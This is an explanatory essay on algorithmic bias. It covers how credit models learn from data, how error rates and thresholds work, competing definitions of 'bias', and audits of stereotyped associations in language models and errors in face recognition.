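# How bias arises in data-driven systems, and how it is defined by the harm it does

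## How a system learns patterns from data

Algorithmic bias is the usual name for unequal treatment of groups by computer systems, especially those that learn from records of past cases. Banks use such systems to decide on loans, employers to sort job applications, welfare offices to select claims to check, and armed forces to help choose targets. The unequal treatment can arise without anyone intending it, and without any rule in the program that mentions a group. Writers disagree about which unequal treatment should be called bias, and their disagreement is hard to follow without knowing roughly how a system learns its rules.

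People were learning patterns from data long before computers. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley used parish records of births and deaths in the town of Breslau to work out how many people of each age were alive there. From his table he could estimate the odds that a person of a given age would die within the year, without a theory of why people die, and use those odds to price an annuity, a fixed yearly payment for life. Hardt and Recht (2021) write in their machine learning textbook, *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, that "prediction requires no physics", because unknown outcomes often follow patterns in past ones. Machine learning, the practice of building systems that derive their rules from data, relies on the same assumption.

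### From past loans to a rule

Suppose a bank wants to predict which applicants will repay a loan. Researchers still often use a set of records covering 1,000 loans that a regional bank in southern Germany made between 1973 and 1975. *Representation Fidelity* (2026), a study of how well automated decisions fit the people they concern, used these records as its starting point, partly because the task is real and the data have few features.

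A feature is a recorded property of a case that the system may use. UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected edition of the records, lists 20 features, including the state of the borrower's checking account, the length and purpose of the loan, savings, age, job, and whether the borrower had a telephone landline. Each loan also has a label, the recorded answer the system must learn to predict. Here the label is "good" if the borrower kept to the contract and "bad" otherwise; 700 loans are good and 300 are bad. The past cases the system learns from are its training data, and the rule it learns is the model.

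Someone had to choose the label. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in the *Introduction* to their textbook on fairness and machine learning, point out that creditworthiness is a concept lenders made up for their own purposes, not a property that people simply have or lack. In the German records it means paying every instalment on time, so a borrower who repaid the whole sum but missed a date would count as bad.

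Fitting a model means adjusting a rule until it makes few errors on the training data. Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron, an image-sorting machine of 1957, is a simple example. It multiplied the brightness of each of 400 picture points by a weight and added up the results. If the total was positive, it put the picture in one class; otherwise, it put it in the other. When the answer was wrong, the machine shifted the weights slightly in the direction of the correct answer. According to Hardt and Recht, a descendant of this procedure is still the main method in machine learning. Lenders generally prefer logistic regression, which gives a probability instead of a yes or no. To fit it, the computer looks for the weights that make the outcomes in the training data as probable as possible.

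Szepannek and Lübke (2021), in *Facing the Challenges of Developing Fair Risk Scoring Models*, did this with the German loans. They trained their model on a random 70% of the records and kept the other 30% for testing. The final model uses five features. They converted its weights into points, as banks commonly do, with more points for less risk, so anyone can score an applicant by hand. The two applicants below are invented, but the points come from Szepannek and Lübke's model.

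| Feature | Applicant A | Points | Applicant B | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting points | | 441 | | 441 |
| Checking account | 200 marks or more | +29 | none | −17 |
| Length of loan | 12 months | +10 | 24 months | −5 |
| Purpose | furniture | +17 | furniture | +17 |
| Credit history | existing loans repaid on time so far | 0 | the same | 0 |
| Savings | none known | −5 | none known | −5 |
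| Total | | 492 | | 431 |
| Estimated risk of default | | 6.5% | | 37% |

The last row is calculated from the scale. A total of 500 points means the odds of default are 1 to 19, a risk of 5%, and the odds double with every 20-point drop. Applicant B is 69 points below 500, so the odds are 1/19 × 2^(69/20), or about 0.58, and the risk is 0.58 / 1.58, or 37%.

### From a score to a decision

A score has no effect until someone attaches an action to it, usually by setting a threshold above which the bank refuses the loan. Szepannek and Lübke tried thresholds of 30% and 50% risk. Applicant A gets the loan under both, but Applicant B gets it only under the 50% threshold, although nothing about the applicant or the model has changed.

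The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, which can't be learned from the training data. The UCI Machine Learning Repository lists costs for the original edition of the German data: 5 for accepting a bad customer and 1 for turning away a good one. If an applicant's risk of default is p, lending costs 5p on average and refusing costs 1 − p. The two are equal at p = 1/6, so the bank should lend only when the risk is below about 17%. A threshold of 50% treats both mistakes as equally bad, while one of 30% treats a bad loan as a little over twice as bad as turning away a good customer. Choosing a threshold therefore involves a judgement about money and people, even if nobody writes it down.

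If applicant B repays, the 37% was not necessarily wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* entry similarly notes that a crime-prediction score of 0.7 can be accurate because seven in ten of the people who receive it reoffend, whatever any one of them does. The score describes how often people with the same recorded features had the outcome, but it is used to make a decision about one person.

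### Correlation without reasons

The fitting procedure picks up whatever goes together with the label in the training data, without access to the reason. A clerical error in the German records illustrates this. The popular edition reversed the code for "foreign worker", so that about 96% of the borrowers appeared to be foreign workers when the true figure was about 4%. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris et al., 2022) notes that the mistake had no effect on numerical results. The procedure used only two codes, one of which went with default more often than the other, so the error could mislead only people reading the results.

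Sometimes a correlation looks wrong to anyone who knows the business. In Szepannek and Lübke's training data, 46% of borrowers who owned real estate defaulted, compared with 21% of those with no known property. They saw no plausible reason why owning real estate should make a borrower riskier, so they removed the feature by hand. There may have been a reason (perhaps owners borrowed larger sums), but a fitting procedure doesn't require one. If the feature had stayed in, the model could have rated applicants as riskier for owning property.

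This indifference is also much of the method's appeal, because a lender no longer has to guess in advance which facts matter, and lenders often guess poorly. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan cite a 2002 study by Gates, Perry and Zorn in which automated assessment of loan applications was more accurate and less racially unequal than human assessment.

### Whether the pattern holds for new cases

A system that memorized the 1,000 German loans would make no errors on them but would be of no use to a bank. A useful model must generalize, meaning that it also does well on cases it was not trained on. Szepannek and Lübke therefore kept some loans aside for testing. They report a Gini coefficient of 0.554 on these loans, which means that, given one borrower who defaulted and one who repaid, the model ranks the defaulter as riskier about 78% of the time. With so few loans, this figure is rough, and anything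 from 72% to 83% is compatible with the data.

A test of this kind still draws its cases from the same bank and the same years as the training data. In *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009) examined how a model performs when conditions change. They fitted a model to American subprime mortgages (home loans to people with weak credit) issued from 1997 to 2000, and used it to predict defaults within two years on later loans. For loans issued in 2004, the model predicted a default rate of about 6%, but the actual rate was 13.9%. For 2006 loans, the average prediction was 25.5 percentage points too low.

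Rajan and colleagues attribute the errors to lenders' behaviour. Over those years lenders sold more and more of their loans to investors, who saw little beyond the credit score and the other recorded features. A lender who would not bear the loss had less reason to find out whether a borrower's job was secure, or whether an appraiser had inflated the value of the house. So borrowers with the same recorded features became riskier. Falling house prices account for part of the later errors, but the gap was already there for loans whose first two years were years of rising prices. About half of the error remained even when they gave the model the future course of house prices, which no forecaster could have known. As a check, they also predicted defaults in 1999 and 2000 for loans with little paperwork, using loans from the years just before, when lenders' habits had changed little. The average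 error was close to zero.

The old cases can differ from the new ones from the start. The German records contain only people the bank had given loans to, so a model fitted to these records has no direct evidence about the kind of applicant the bank turned away.

### Counting the errors

Every model of this kind makes mistakes, and much of the argument about unequal treatment is about who is affected by them. Suppose a system scores 1,000 loan applicants, of whom 100 will default. It flags 80 of those 100 as bad risks, but also flags 90 of the 900 who would repay.

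| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will default | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Will repay | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of a group that has the trait in question, here 100 of 1,000, or 10%. The false negative rate is the share of people with the trait whom the system misses: 20 of 100, or 20%. The false positive rate is the share of people without the trait whom the system wrongly flags: 90 of 900, or 10%. A rejected applicant may care more about a fourth number, the share of flags that are correct. That is 80 of 170, or 47%, so more than half of the people this system flags would have repaid. (The Stanford Encyclopedia entry uses "false positive rate" for the share of flags that are wrong, which is 53% here. Most writers divide by the people without the trait, and the two figures can lie far apart.)

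Overall accuracy is a poor guide to any of this. The system gets 890 of 1,000 cases right (89%), but one that flagged nobody would get 900 right (90%).

The share of correct flags also depends heavily on the base rate. If only 50 of the 1,000 applicants were future defaulters and both error rates stayed the same, the system would flag 40 of them and 95 of the others, and the share of correct flags would drop from 47% to 30%. Two groups with different base rates can therefore fare equally on one measure and unequally on another, which is why tests of equal treatment can conflict. The German records were compiled with far more bad loans than the bank really had, 30% instead of roughly 5%, so applicant B's risk of 37% falls to about 7% when adjusted to the bank's actual base rate.

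### Language models

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text in the same broad way. They learn to predict the next piece of a text from what comes before it, and the text itself supplies the label, so nobody has to write one. In their textbook, Hardt and Recht call this self supervision. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, this first stage of training uses billions or trillions of examples. Developers then train the model further. They may have people compare its answers and reward the kind they prefer or, for mathematics and computer code, use an automatic check to determine which answers are rewarded. Anthropic (2026) describes training its model Claude Sonnet 5.5 on a mix of internet text, other datasets and text generated by other models, followed by "substantial post-training"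 to make it a useful assistant. Such a model learns patterns first from what people have written and then from the answers that were rated highly.

### Unequal results without a rule about groups

Szepannek and Lübke ran one more experiment with the German loans. The records do not reliably show a borrower's sex, so they invented one for each borrower, loosely tied to the state of the checking account so that women more often had healthier accounts. They did not give it to the model. In one version of the experiment, women still averaged 464 points and men 438, on a scale where a score 20 points lower means double the odds of default. Nobody had set out to disadvantage men. Because of how sex was assigned, the men also defaulted more often. Is a system that treats groups differently in this way biased, and if so, what makes it biased?

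## What the word bias means

Writers on algorithms use the word "bias" in at least four senses. Statisticians use it for the average error of an estimation method. In machine learning it can also mean the assumptions a system needs to predict anything new. Some philosophers apply it to any departure from a standard, and in most public arguments it means unfair treatment. A credit model that gives men lower scores may therefore be biased in some of these senses but not others.

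The word "bias" was originally neutral. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (Ghosh and Wilson, 2025) traces it to an Old French word for a slant. It entered English through the game of bowls, in which players roll balls that are heavier on one side and so travel in a curve.

### The average error of an estimate

Suppose a bank wants to know how often people in one small trade default, and it has records of only ten loans to them. The obvious estimate is the share of the ten that went bad. Another ten loans would have given another figure, so statisticians judge the method by its average over all the samples the bank might have drawn. They write this average as E[estimate], the expected value of the estimate, and define

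bias = E[estimate] − true value

If the true default rate is 30%, the share of bad loans in samples of ten also averages 30%, and the bias is zero. Individual samples still scatter widely. A sample with one bad loan gives an estimate of 10%, and a sample with five gives 50%. Variance measures this scatter as the average squared distance between the estimate and its own average.

Bias and variance both matter when the bank uses its estimate to predict a new loan, which counts as 1 if the borrower defaults and 0 if not. The prediction error is the sum of three gaps: from the outcome to the true rate, from the true rate to the average estimate, and from the average estimate to the one the bank happened to get. Square that sum and average it over many samples and many new loans. The cross-products drop out, because outcomes vary around the true rate, and estimates around their own average, independently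 of each other. That leaves

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Noise is the part of the error that comes from the outcomes themselves. Even a bank that knew the default rate exactly could not predict which borrowers would default.

Now suppose the bank knows that 20% of all its borrowers default, and it estimates the default rate for the small trade as the midpoint between 20% and the share of the ten loans that defaulted. This method is biased, but it has the lower error.

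| | Share of the ten loans | Midpoint between that share and 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate | 30% | 25% |
| Bias | 0 | −0.05 |
| Bias² | 0 | 0.0025 |
| Variance | 0.0210 | 0.0053 |
| Noise | 0.2100 | 0.2100 |
| Expected squared error | 0.2310 | 0.2178 |

Noise makes up most of both totals. Without it, the biased method typically misses the true rate by about 9 percentage points and the unbiased method by about 14.

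The same method does worse for a trade in which only 5% of borrowers default. The midpoint averages 12.5%, and it typically misses by about 8 points, compared with 7 for the plain share. These borrowers look riskier than they are because the bank has few records of them and its other customers default more often, and they might well call that unfair.

Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat described this trade-off between bias and variance in 1992, and engineers now make it routinely, for example when they discard outliers or stop training early. According to *AI biases as asymmetries* (Waters and Honenberger, 2025), accepting more bias to reduce variance helps mainly when data are scarce or noisy, or when the new cases are unlikely to resemble the old ones. They add that the benefit is only relative, since a method with the same variance and less bias would be better.

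### The assumptions a learner needs

In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell used the word in another technical sense, to mean "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the training data. Researchers now call this inductive bias. Mitchell argued that no system can learn without it.

For example, a bank records three yes-or-no facts about each applicant, which makes eight kinds of applicant. Its past loans cover five of those kinds, and everyone of the same kind behaved alike. A rule has to predict default or repayment for each of the eight kinds. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 rules that agree with every past loan and differ only on the three kinds the bank has never seen. For each unseen kind, four of these rules predict default and the other four predict repayment. Choosing among the eight rules therefore requires something beyond the data.

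In the German credit model, the points system is part of this bias. Each feature adds or subtracts the same number of points regardless of the applicant's other features. Another model might let savings matter only for long loans and fit the records about as well. Mitchell listed several legitimate grounds for such choices, including knowledge of the subject, knowledge of where the data came from, and a preference for simple rules.

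People rely on assumptions of this kind too. Johnson (2024), in *Varieties of Bias*, gives the example of shaded circles on a flat page, which look like bumps and hollows because the human visual system works as if light came from above, as it usually does outdoors. Johnson defends a "functional" account on which social biases work the same way. They lead an evaluator to infer from the fact that an applicant is a woman that she is unsuited to mathematics, when the evidence leaves the matter open. On this account, bias "exists anywhere induction does" and is not bad in itself.

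Mitchell shows that a learner needs some assumption, but not that every assumption is a good one. Waters and Honenberger point out that one of the rules that fit the data will get every new case wrong, as one of the eight does in the bank example.

### Departure from a standard

Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, write that bias "simply refers to deviation from a standard", a definition that covers both statistical and moral complaints. An estimate can deviate from a true value, a judgement from a moral norm, and a decision from the law. They cite figures in which women made up 7.8% of American aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists. Both professions are biased relative to the share of women in the population. Whether either is morally biased depends on the right moral standard and on how people enter the profession. Fazelpour and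 Danks (2021), in *Algorithmic bias*, add that the deviation must be systematic, which excludes random error.

Without that addition, the definition covers too much. Waters and Honenberger object that every crime would count as a bias, since it deviates from the standard of legal behaviour, and so would an athlete's performance in a failed tryout.

The philosopher Thomas Kelly offers a narrower account in his 2022 book *Bias: A Philosophical Study*. He argues that when people use the word as a criticism, they mean a systematic departure from a genuine norm. This still seems to include ordinary mistakes, such as getting long division wrong in the same way every time. A review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* adds the example of a basketball referee who penalises the attacker whenever a defender steps into the attacker's path, although the foul is the defender's. The referee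 does this to both teams equally often. The calls depart systematically from the rules, but the referee seems incompetent rather than biased.

Kelly replies to such cases that he is sharpening a loose concept, not trying to match every ordinary use of the word. He also observes that typical biases break a symmetry, a requirement to treat like cases alike. This handles the referee better than the original account does, because a referee who makes the same mistake against both teams treats them alike, while one who made it against only one team would look biased. But someone still has to decide which cases are alike, since, as the reviewer notes, a team that hires the better players is not biased against the worse ones.

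Kelly also allows a sense of the word that carries no criticism, as in "a biased coin". Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues against positing such a sense and suggests that people who use the word this way misuse it. Kelly disputes this in *In defense of bias* (2025). Even if Berker is right about ordinary English, statisticians could keep the word as a technical term.

Waters and Honenberger apply Kelly's idea to AI. They define bias as the violation of a symmetry standard that is relevant in the context, and hold that a violation is objectionable for at least one of three reasons:

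- It makes the system less accurate. A transcription program built for courtrooms may mishear everyday words as legal terms.
- It treats people unfairly. Their example is a model for predicting reoffending that wrongly flags African Americans more often than white Americans.
- It departs from a sound way of reasoning. Nurses may trust a diagnostic machine more than the evidence warrants, for instance.

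One fault can count as bias in two ways. A food charity that promises to rank applications by need but puts those from certain districts last breaks its own procedure and also treats people unequally. Other disparities are harmless. On this view, a prostate cancer model that produces more false alarms for men than for women needs no correction.

The list helps someone inspecting a system, because an inaccurate model and an unfair one may need different remedies. But it does not settle what is unfair. Waters and Honenberger describe unfair treatment as putting some people at a disadvantage with "no legitimate reason for the different treatment", and disputes about unfairness are usually about which reasons are legitimate.

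### Systematic and unfair discrimination

Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum put unfairness into the definition itself. In a 1996 paper that Ghosh and Wilson describe as the first to address bias in computer systems explicitly, they called a system biased if it "systematically and unfairly" discriminates against some individuals or groups in favour of others. (They also sorted such bias by whether it comes from society, from technical choices or from later use.)

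A system is biased only if its discrimination is both systematic and unfair. If a disk failure wipes out a random handful of loan applications, those applicants lose their chance through no fault of their own, but the discrimination is not systematic because there is no pattern in who loses. For Friedman and Nissenbaum, discrimination is unfair when it denies someone a good, or imposes something undesirable, on unreasonable or inappropriate grounds. A bank that always refuses people with foreign surnames is therefore biased, whereas always refusing people who have repeatedly failed to repay is systematic but reasonable. Neither condition requires anyone to have intended the result.

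Whether the credit model that scored men lower is biased depends on the sense of the word. It has inductive bias, as every learned model does. It is also biased in the neutral sense, relative to a standard of equal average scores. If the predicted risks match how often men and women default, it has no statistical bias for either group. Whether it is morally biased depends on whether the state of a checking account is a reasonable ground for judging a borrower, which cannot be determined from the scores.

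### Three hard cases

A company trains a self-driving car on London streets, and the car drives better there than anywhere else. Danks and London discuss a similar case, an American car with training data only from Pittsburgh. Such a car may have no statistical bias relative to Pittsburgh traffic but still be biased relative to traffic in the whole country. Fazelpour and Danks similarly say that software for predicting which students will succeed can be unbiased at one university and biased at another without any change to the code. So whether the London car is biased depends on where it is supposed to drive. If its owner takes it to Paris and it keeps to the left, it is extremely dangerous but not unfair, because it endangers more or less everyone on the road. It would be unfair if the company sold it across Britain even though the car recognised pedestrians less reliably in poorer towns,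 where the company had not bothered to collect data.

The next case is an accurate model of an unjust world. Fazelpour and Danks imagine a university where racism makes it harder for minority students to succeed. Suppose that 60% of these students graduate, compared with 75% of the others, and a model predicts exactly that. It has no statistical bias as an estimate of what happens at this university. If the university uses it to turn minority applicants away, it makes them suffer for its own racism, which is unfair on most views. If it uses the same predictions to decide who gets extra tutoring, the students it has wronged benefit. Whether the model is biased in the moral sense therefore depends on both the model and its use, and cannot be determined by testing the model alone. Waters and Honenberger would keep the accurate picture but stop it from leading to unfair decisions.

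Suppose the university changes the model so that it predicts 75% for both groups. The estimate for minority students is then 15 percentage points too high, so the correction creates a statistical bias. Danks and London defend this kind of change in some circumstances. A system that allocates health care helps to shape the future population, they argue, so its designers might deliberately introduce a statistical bias to avoid a moral one, by training the system on data that show the world as it ought to be. But if the university admits more minority students and leaves the racism in place, 15 more in every hundred of them will fail to graduate than it expects, and a support office that relies on the corrected figures may overlook them. Some people will also object that the correction treats applicants differently by race. Both sides can use Danks and London's definition to state their standard,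 but it doesn't determine which standard to choose.

### "All systems are biased" and "bias must be removed"

Both claims are common, and both can be true, but they use the word "bias" in different senses. Every system that learns has inductive bias, and every system departs from some standard. People who want bias removed normally mean unfair treatment. Confusing these senses can lead people to demand a system with no leanings at all, which engineers cannot build. Developers can also use the confusion as an excuse, and Waters and Honenberger worry that they will dismiss complaints about unfairness by saying that bias is inevitable and often useful.

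Ghosh and Wilson use a hypothetical flu vaccination programme to separate the two claims. A model prioritises older adults and young children. It treats people differently by age, so it has an age bias in a neutral sense. Removing that bias would be unfair to the people most at risk from flu.

One version of the claim that all systems are biased does involve moral standards. Danks and London consider a sensitive attribute, such as sex or race, that carries real information about the outcome. Using the attribute may break a moral or legal norm, but leaving it out makes the predictions less accurate. In such cases, no system can be unbiased by every standard. This limits what engineers can achieve, but it does not justify any particular system, since some of the available options may be much worse than others.

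### Neutral or moral?

The main argument for a neutral sense is that it lets people measure a difference before they judge it. Two people who disagree about whether men should get lower credit scores can still agree that the gap is 26 points. Danks and London give the example of a self-driving car that protects its passengers first. Whether people call it biased depends on whether they think all lives count equally or passengers may come first. If each side has to name its standard, the disagreement is at least clear. Danks and London argue that no one can tell from the word "bias" alone how large the deviation is or whether it is objectionable.

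A defender of the moral sense can reply that measurement is less neutral than this suggests. Groups differ in endless ways, and nobody measures most of them. People measure the gap between men and women, rather than the one between people with odd and even house numbers, because they already suspect that it matters. Fazelpour and Danks, who mostly use the neutral sense, accept that a developer's choice of what to measure reflects a judgement about what is important.

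The case for the moral sense is that it matches what people object to. A rejected applicant who calls a system biased is complaining of unfair treatment, and an answer about deviation from a standard does not address that complaint. Kelly's account also treats bias as something bad, and Johnson credits it with explaining why people so often disagree about who is biased: they disagree about the norms. The account also helps explain why people rarely find bias in themselves, since they check their conduct against norms they already accept.

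The same fact can also count against the moral sense. If bias is unfair by definition, a company that considers its system fair can report that it found no bias, and publish no figures. Under a neutral definition, it would have to disclose the difference and then defend it. This seems a good reason to prefer the neutral sense for audits and research, if the standard is stated. It is a weaker reason in a complaint or a court case, where people want to know whether the system is fair. Definitions based on harm start from that question.

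### How researchers use the word

Ghosh and Wilson reviewed 189 papers on bias in AI systems and language models, drawn from four leading conferences and publishers over the ten years up to January 2025. Only 34 defined bias in words. Of the other 155 (82%), 61 offered only examples, such as a translation program that assumes a doctor is a man, and 94 treated bias purely as a mathematical quantity. An earlier review, by Blodgett and colleagues in 2020, had found similar confusion in research on language processing and urged researchers to define the term.

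The 82% figure is weak evidence of how researchers use the statistical sense of bias, because Ghosh and Wilson left out papers on technical biases unrelated to human identity. They also don't count a formula as a definition, although a formula can be more exact than a sentence. But a formula often comes without a reason to think that a higher number is worse. One of the papers they quote measures gender bias in image search by the difference between the numbers of men and women in the results. A search for "nurse" scores zero if it returns equal numbers. Most nurses are women, so results that accurately reflected the profession would count as biased, and the formula includes no reason for treating an equal split as the right standard.

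## Bias that comes with the data

An unequal result can have several causes, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another. Two classifications of these causes are in common use.

Friedman and Nissenbaum's 1996 paper divides bias into three kinds. As the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science summarises it, pre-existing bias comes from social institutions and practices, technical bias comes from technical constraints, and emergent bias arises in the context of use. A lending program that gives lower scores to applicants from poor neighbourhoods has pre-existing bias. An airline booking system that fits only a few flights on a screen has technical bias, because travel agents mostly book from the first screen and so favour whichever flights the sorting rule puts there. Their best example of emergent bias is the program that matched American medical graduates with hospitals. It dated from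 the early 1950s, when few doctors were married to each other, and it served couples badly once more women entered medicine.

*A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) follows a learned system from data collection to use and identifies seven points at which harm can enter. Historical, representation and measurement bias lie in the data. The other four come later: aggregation bias when developers fit one model to groups that need different ones, learning bias when they choose a training goal that worsens performance on rare cases, evaluation bias when they test on unsuitable data, and deployment bias when people use the system for something it was not built for. Suresh and Guttag dislike the phrase "biased data" because it hides the process that produced the data. They also accept that their categories overlap, so one system can have several of these faults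 at once.

### Historical bias

Historical bias arises when the data are accurate but the world they describe is unjust. For example, a university's records may accurately show low graduation rates for minority students when the university's own racism holds those rates down. Much of what language models learn from text also reflects historical bias.

The classic study is *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017). The researchers examined word embeddings, then a standard component of language software. An embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, 300 in this case, that a computer derives from the words appearing near it. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. Caliskan and colleagues used embeddings that other researchers had computed from 840 billion words of web text, and measured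 the similarity of two words by the cosine of the angle between their lists. The cosine is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated.

They modelled their test on the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words with two keys. Most people are faster when flowers share a key with pleasant words than when insects do. For embeddings, similarity takes the place of speed. To test whether men's names are closer than women's names to words about careers, they calculated for each name

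association = average similarity to career words − average similarity to family words

They then took the difference between the average associations of the men's and women's names and divided it by the standard deviation across all the names. The result, called the effect size, is zero if the two averages are equal and can't exceed 2.

"Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases" tested word embeddings for associations already documented in people and found every one. Flowers were closer than insects to pleasant words (effect size 1.50), and European American names were closer than African American names to pleasant words (1.41). Male names were more associated with careers and female names with family (1.81). The paper also tested names from an experiment in which economists answered 1,300 job advertisements with nearly 5,000 résumés, identical except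 for the name. Applicants with European American names had been 50% more likely to get an interview, and in the embeddings those names were again closer to pleasant words.

The data were accurate in two senses. Across 50 occupations, the strength of the link between an occupation's name and female words had a correlation of 0.90 with women's share of the American workforce in that occupation. This link reflected a fact about employment, whatever the reasons for it. No comparable fact makes one group's names more pleasant than another's, so when the embeddings linked one group's names more closely with pleasant words, they accurately recorded how people write, including their prejudices.

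### Whether current language models still carry these associations

Developers now train chatbots to avoid stereotyped answers, and on direct tests this largely works. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, gave GPT-4 questions that could not be answered from the information supplied, and it correctly chose "not enough info" 98% of the time. They then tried an indirect test. They gave models a list of words about careers and families and asked them to put a man's or a woman's name, such as Ben or Julia, next to each. The score is

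share of career words given a man's name + share of family words given a woman's name − 1

so it runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no preference. Across eight models from 2023 and 2024, Bai and colleagues found stereotyped associations on 19 of 21 topics. In one run, GPT-4 matched all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant ones with "black". The models also made stereotyped decisions, such as choosing Ben to lead a workshop on management and Julia one on weddings, though this tendency was weaker than the associations.

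In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) repeated the test on later models, with and without the step-by-step reasoning many models now do before answering. They averaged the scores over fifteen stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health.

| Models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
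| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

A score of 0.5 means that a model gave three quarters of each kind of word to the stereotyped side. Reasoning lowered the score a great deal in two model families and hardly at all in the others. The OpenAI row compares two different models, so reasoning may not explain the whole drop. Apsel and Jones also tested associations that have nothing to do with social groups. For instance, the word "cause" is neutral but usually appears with bad things such as damage or illness. Reasoning did not reduce these associations in any model. The two researchers suggest that reasoning brings out values the developers trained into the model, which would leave the learned associations in place.

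In one test, however, GPT-5 showed almost no gender stereotyping. Cohen and Kincaid (2026), in *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models*, showed models a word and two pairs, such as "male and career" and "female and family", and asked which pair the word belonged to. They then swapped the genders and counted how many more mistakes the models made. On career and family words, Claude Sonnet 4 did 8.6 percentage points worse when the pairs ran against the stereotype. GPT-5 did only 0.4 points worse, which is indistinguishable from zero. But a model can answer these questions correctly by ignoring gender, whereas Bai and colleagues' questions have no right answer, so the model has only its associations to go on. GPT-5 could therefore do well on Cohen and Kincaid's test and still follow the stereotype on Bai and colleagues'.

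Newer models follow stereotypes when they have to guess. In *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, Bolzoni and Capraro (2026) asked ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, to imagine the child who had written a phrase, such as one about a favourite doll. Those two chose the stereotyped gender about nine times in ten, although that figure includes a few phrases that stated the writer's gender. Models differed in when they departed from the stereotype. Qwen3.6 imagined a boy for every masculine phrase but departed from the stereotype for a quarter of the feminine ones, while Mistral Small 4 departed from it more often for the masculine phrases.

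These guesses may be reasonable, since more girls than boys do write about dolls. *Guilt by Association* (Chen, West and Gonen, 2026) tested associations that can't be defended this way. The researchers gave nine models, most of them small, a description of someone walking past a place such as a cosmetics store, and asked for the person's likely gender. Walking past a shop is almost no evidence of gender, yet mentioning something stereotypically female raised the share of "female" answers from 14.2% to 34.8%. Across all the concepts tested, the shift was 73% as large as when the person was described as taking part, for example by shopping at the store.

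Better record-keeping would not remove associations like these, because the records are already accurate. Someone has to decide which associations a system may act on. Caliskan and colleagues recommended stating explicitly what behaviour is acceptable, and developers now do something like this when they train models on preferred answers. Danks and London defend another option, training on data that show the world as it ought to be. Suresh and Guttag suggest producing such data by deliberately over-sampling or under-sampling some kinds of case.

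### Representation bias

Representation bias arises when the training data contain too few examples of some groups the system will serve. Suresh and Guttag distinguish three ways this can happen. Developers may collect data from the wrong place or period, for example from Boston for a system meant for Indianapolis. A group may be rare even in a perfect sample, as pregnant people are among adults aged 18 to 40. The collection method may also reach some people more easily than others.

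The usual example of uneven collection is Boston's Street Bump app, which used the motion sensors in drivers' phones to detect potholes and report them to the city. In 2013 the researcher Kate Crawford pointed out that poorer and older residents were less likely to own smartphones, so the city might receive fewer reports from their streets and send fewer repair crews there. According to a 2014 White House report on big data, the city had foreseen this problem and gave the app first to its own road inspectors, who drive through every neighbourhood, though people often retell the story as if the harm had happened. Giving the app to inspectors was the right remedy because the sensors worked well and the only problem was uneven coverage.

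The best-known audit of this kind is *Gender Shades*, which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published in 2018. They tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. For test pictures, they collected portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries and graded each person's skin type. The programs were wrong this often:

| Program | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
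|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Breaking the results down by skin type or sex alone would not have revealed the full gap. Standard test sets could also hide it. Suresh and Guttag note that darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of one common set, so a program could get every one of them wrong and still score above 95%.

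The companies had not published their training data, so the audit could not prove that missing faces caused the errors, but later events make it likely. Microsoft said it had expanded its training data, among other changes. When Buolamwini and Deborah Raji repeated the test for a 2019 paper, Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had dropped to 1.5%, Face++'s to 4.1% and IBM's to 17%.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency, runs the main official test of face recognition, which is a different task from guessing someone's sex. In 2019 NIST reported that most algorithms were more accurate for some groups than for others. According to its summary, which Explore AI Ethics (2019) reposted, the gaps were much larger for false positives (matching two different people) than for false negatives (failing to match two photos of the same person).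 Many algorithms produced more false positives for East Asian faces than for white ones, but some algorithms developed in Asia did not, which again suggests that training data matter.

The test is ongoing, and companies can submit new algorithms at any time. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, whose results table dates from March 2025, compares error rates by age, sex and region of birth. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that about 3 in 100,000 pairs of different people wrongly match, then reports how much higher the error rate is for the worst-off group than for the best-off one. NIST attributes the two kinds of error to different causes. False positives occur even with excellent photographs, and a group's rate can rise if the training data includes too few of its members. False negatives depend heavily on the photograph. Poor lighting can underexpose dark skin, and a camera at a fixed height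 catches very tall or short people at a bad angle. A border agency with these problems needs better lighting and cameras, and a larger training set may help little.

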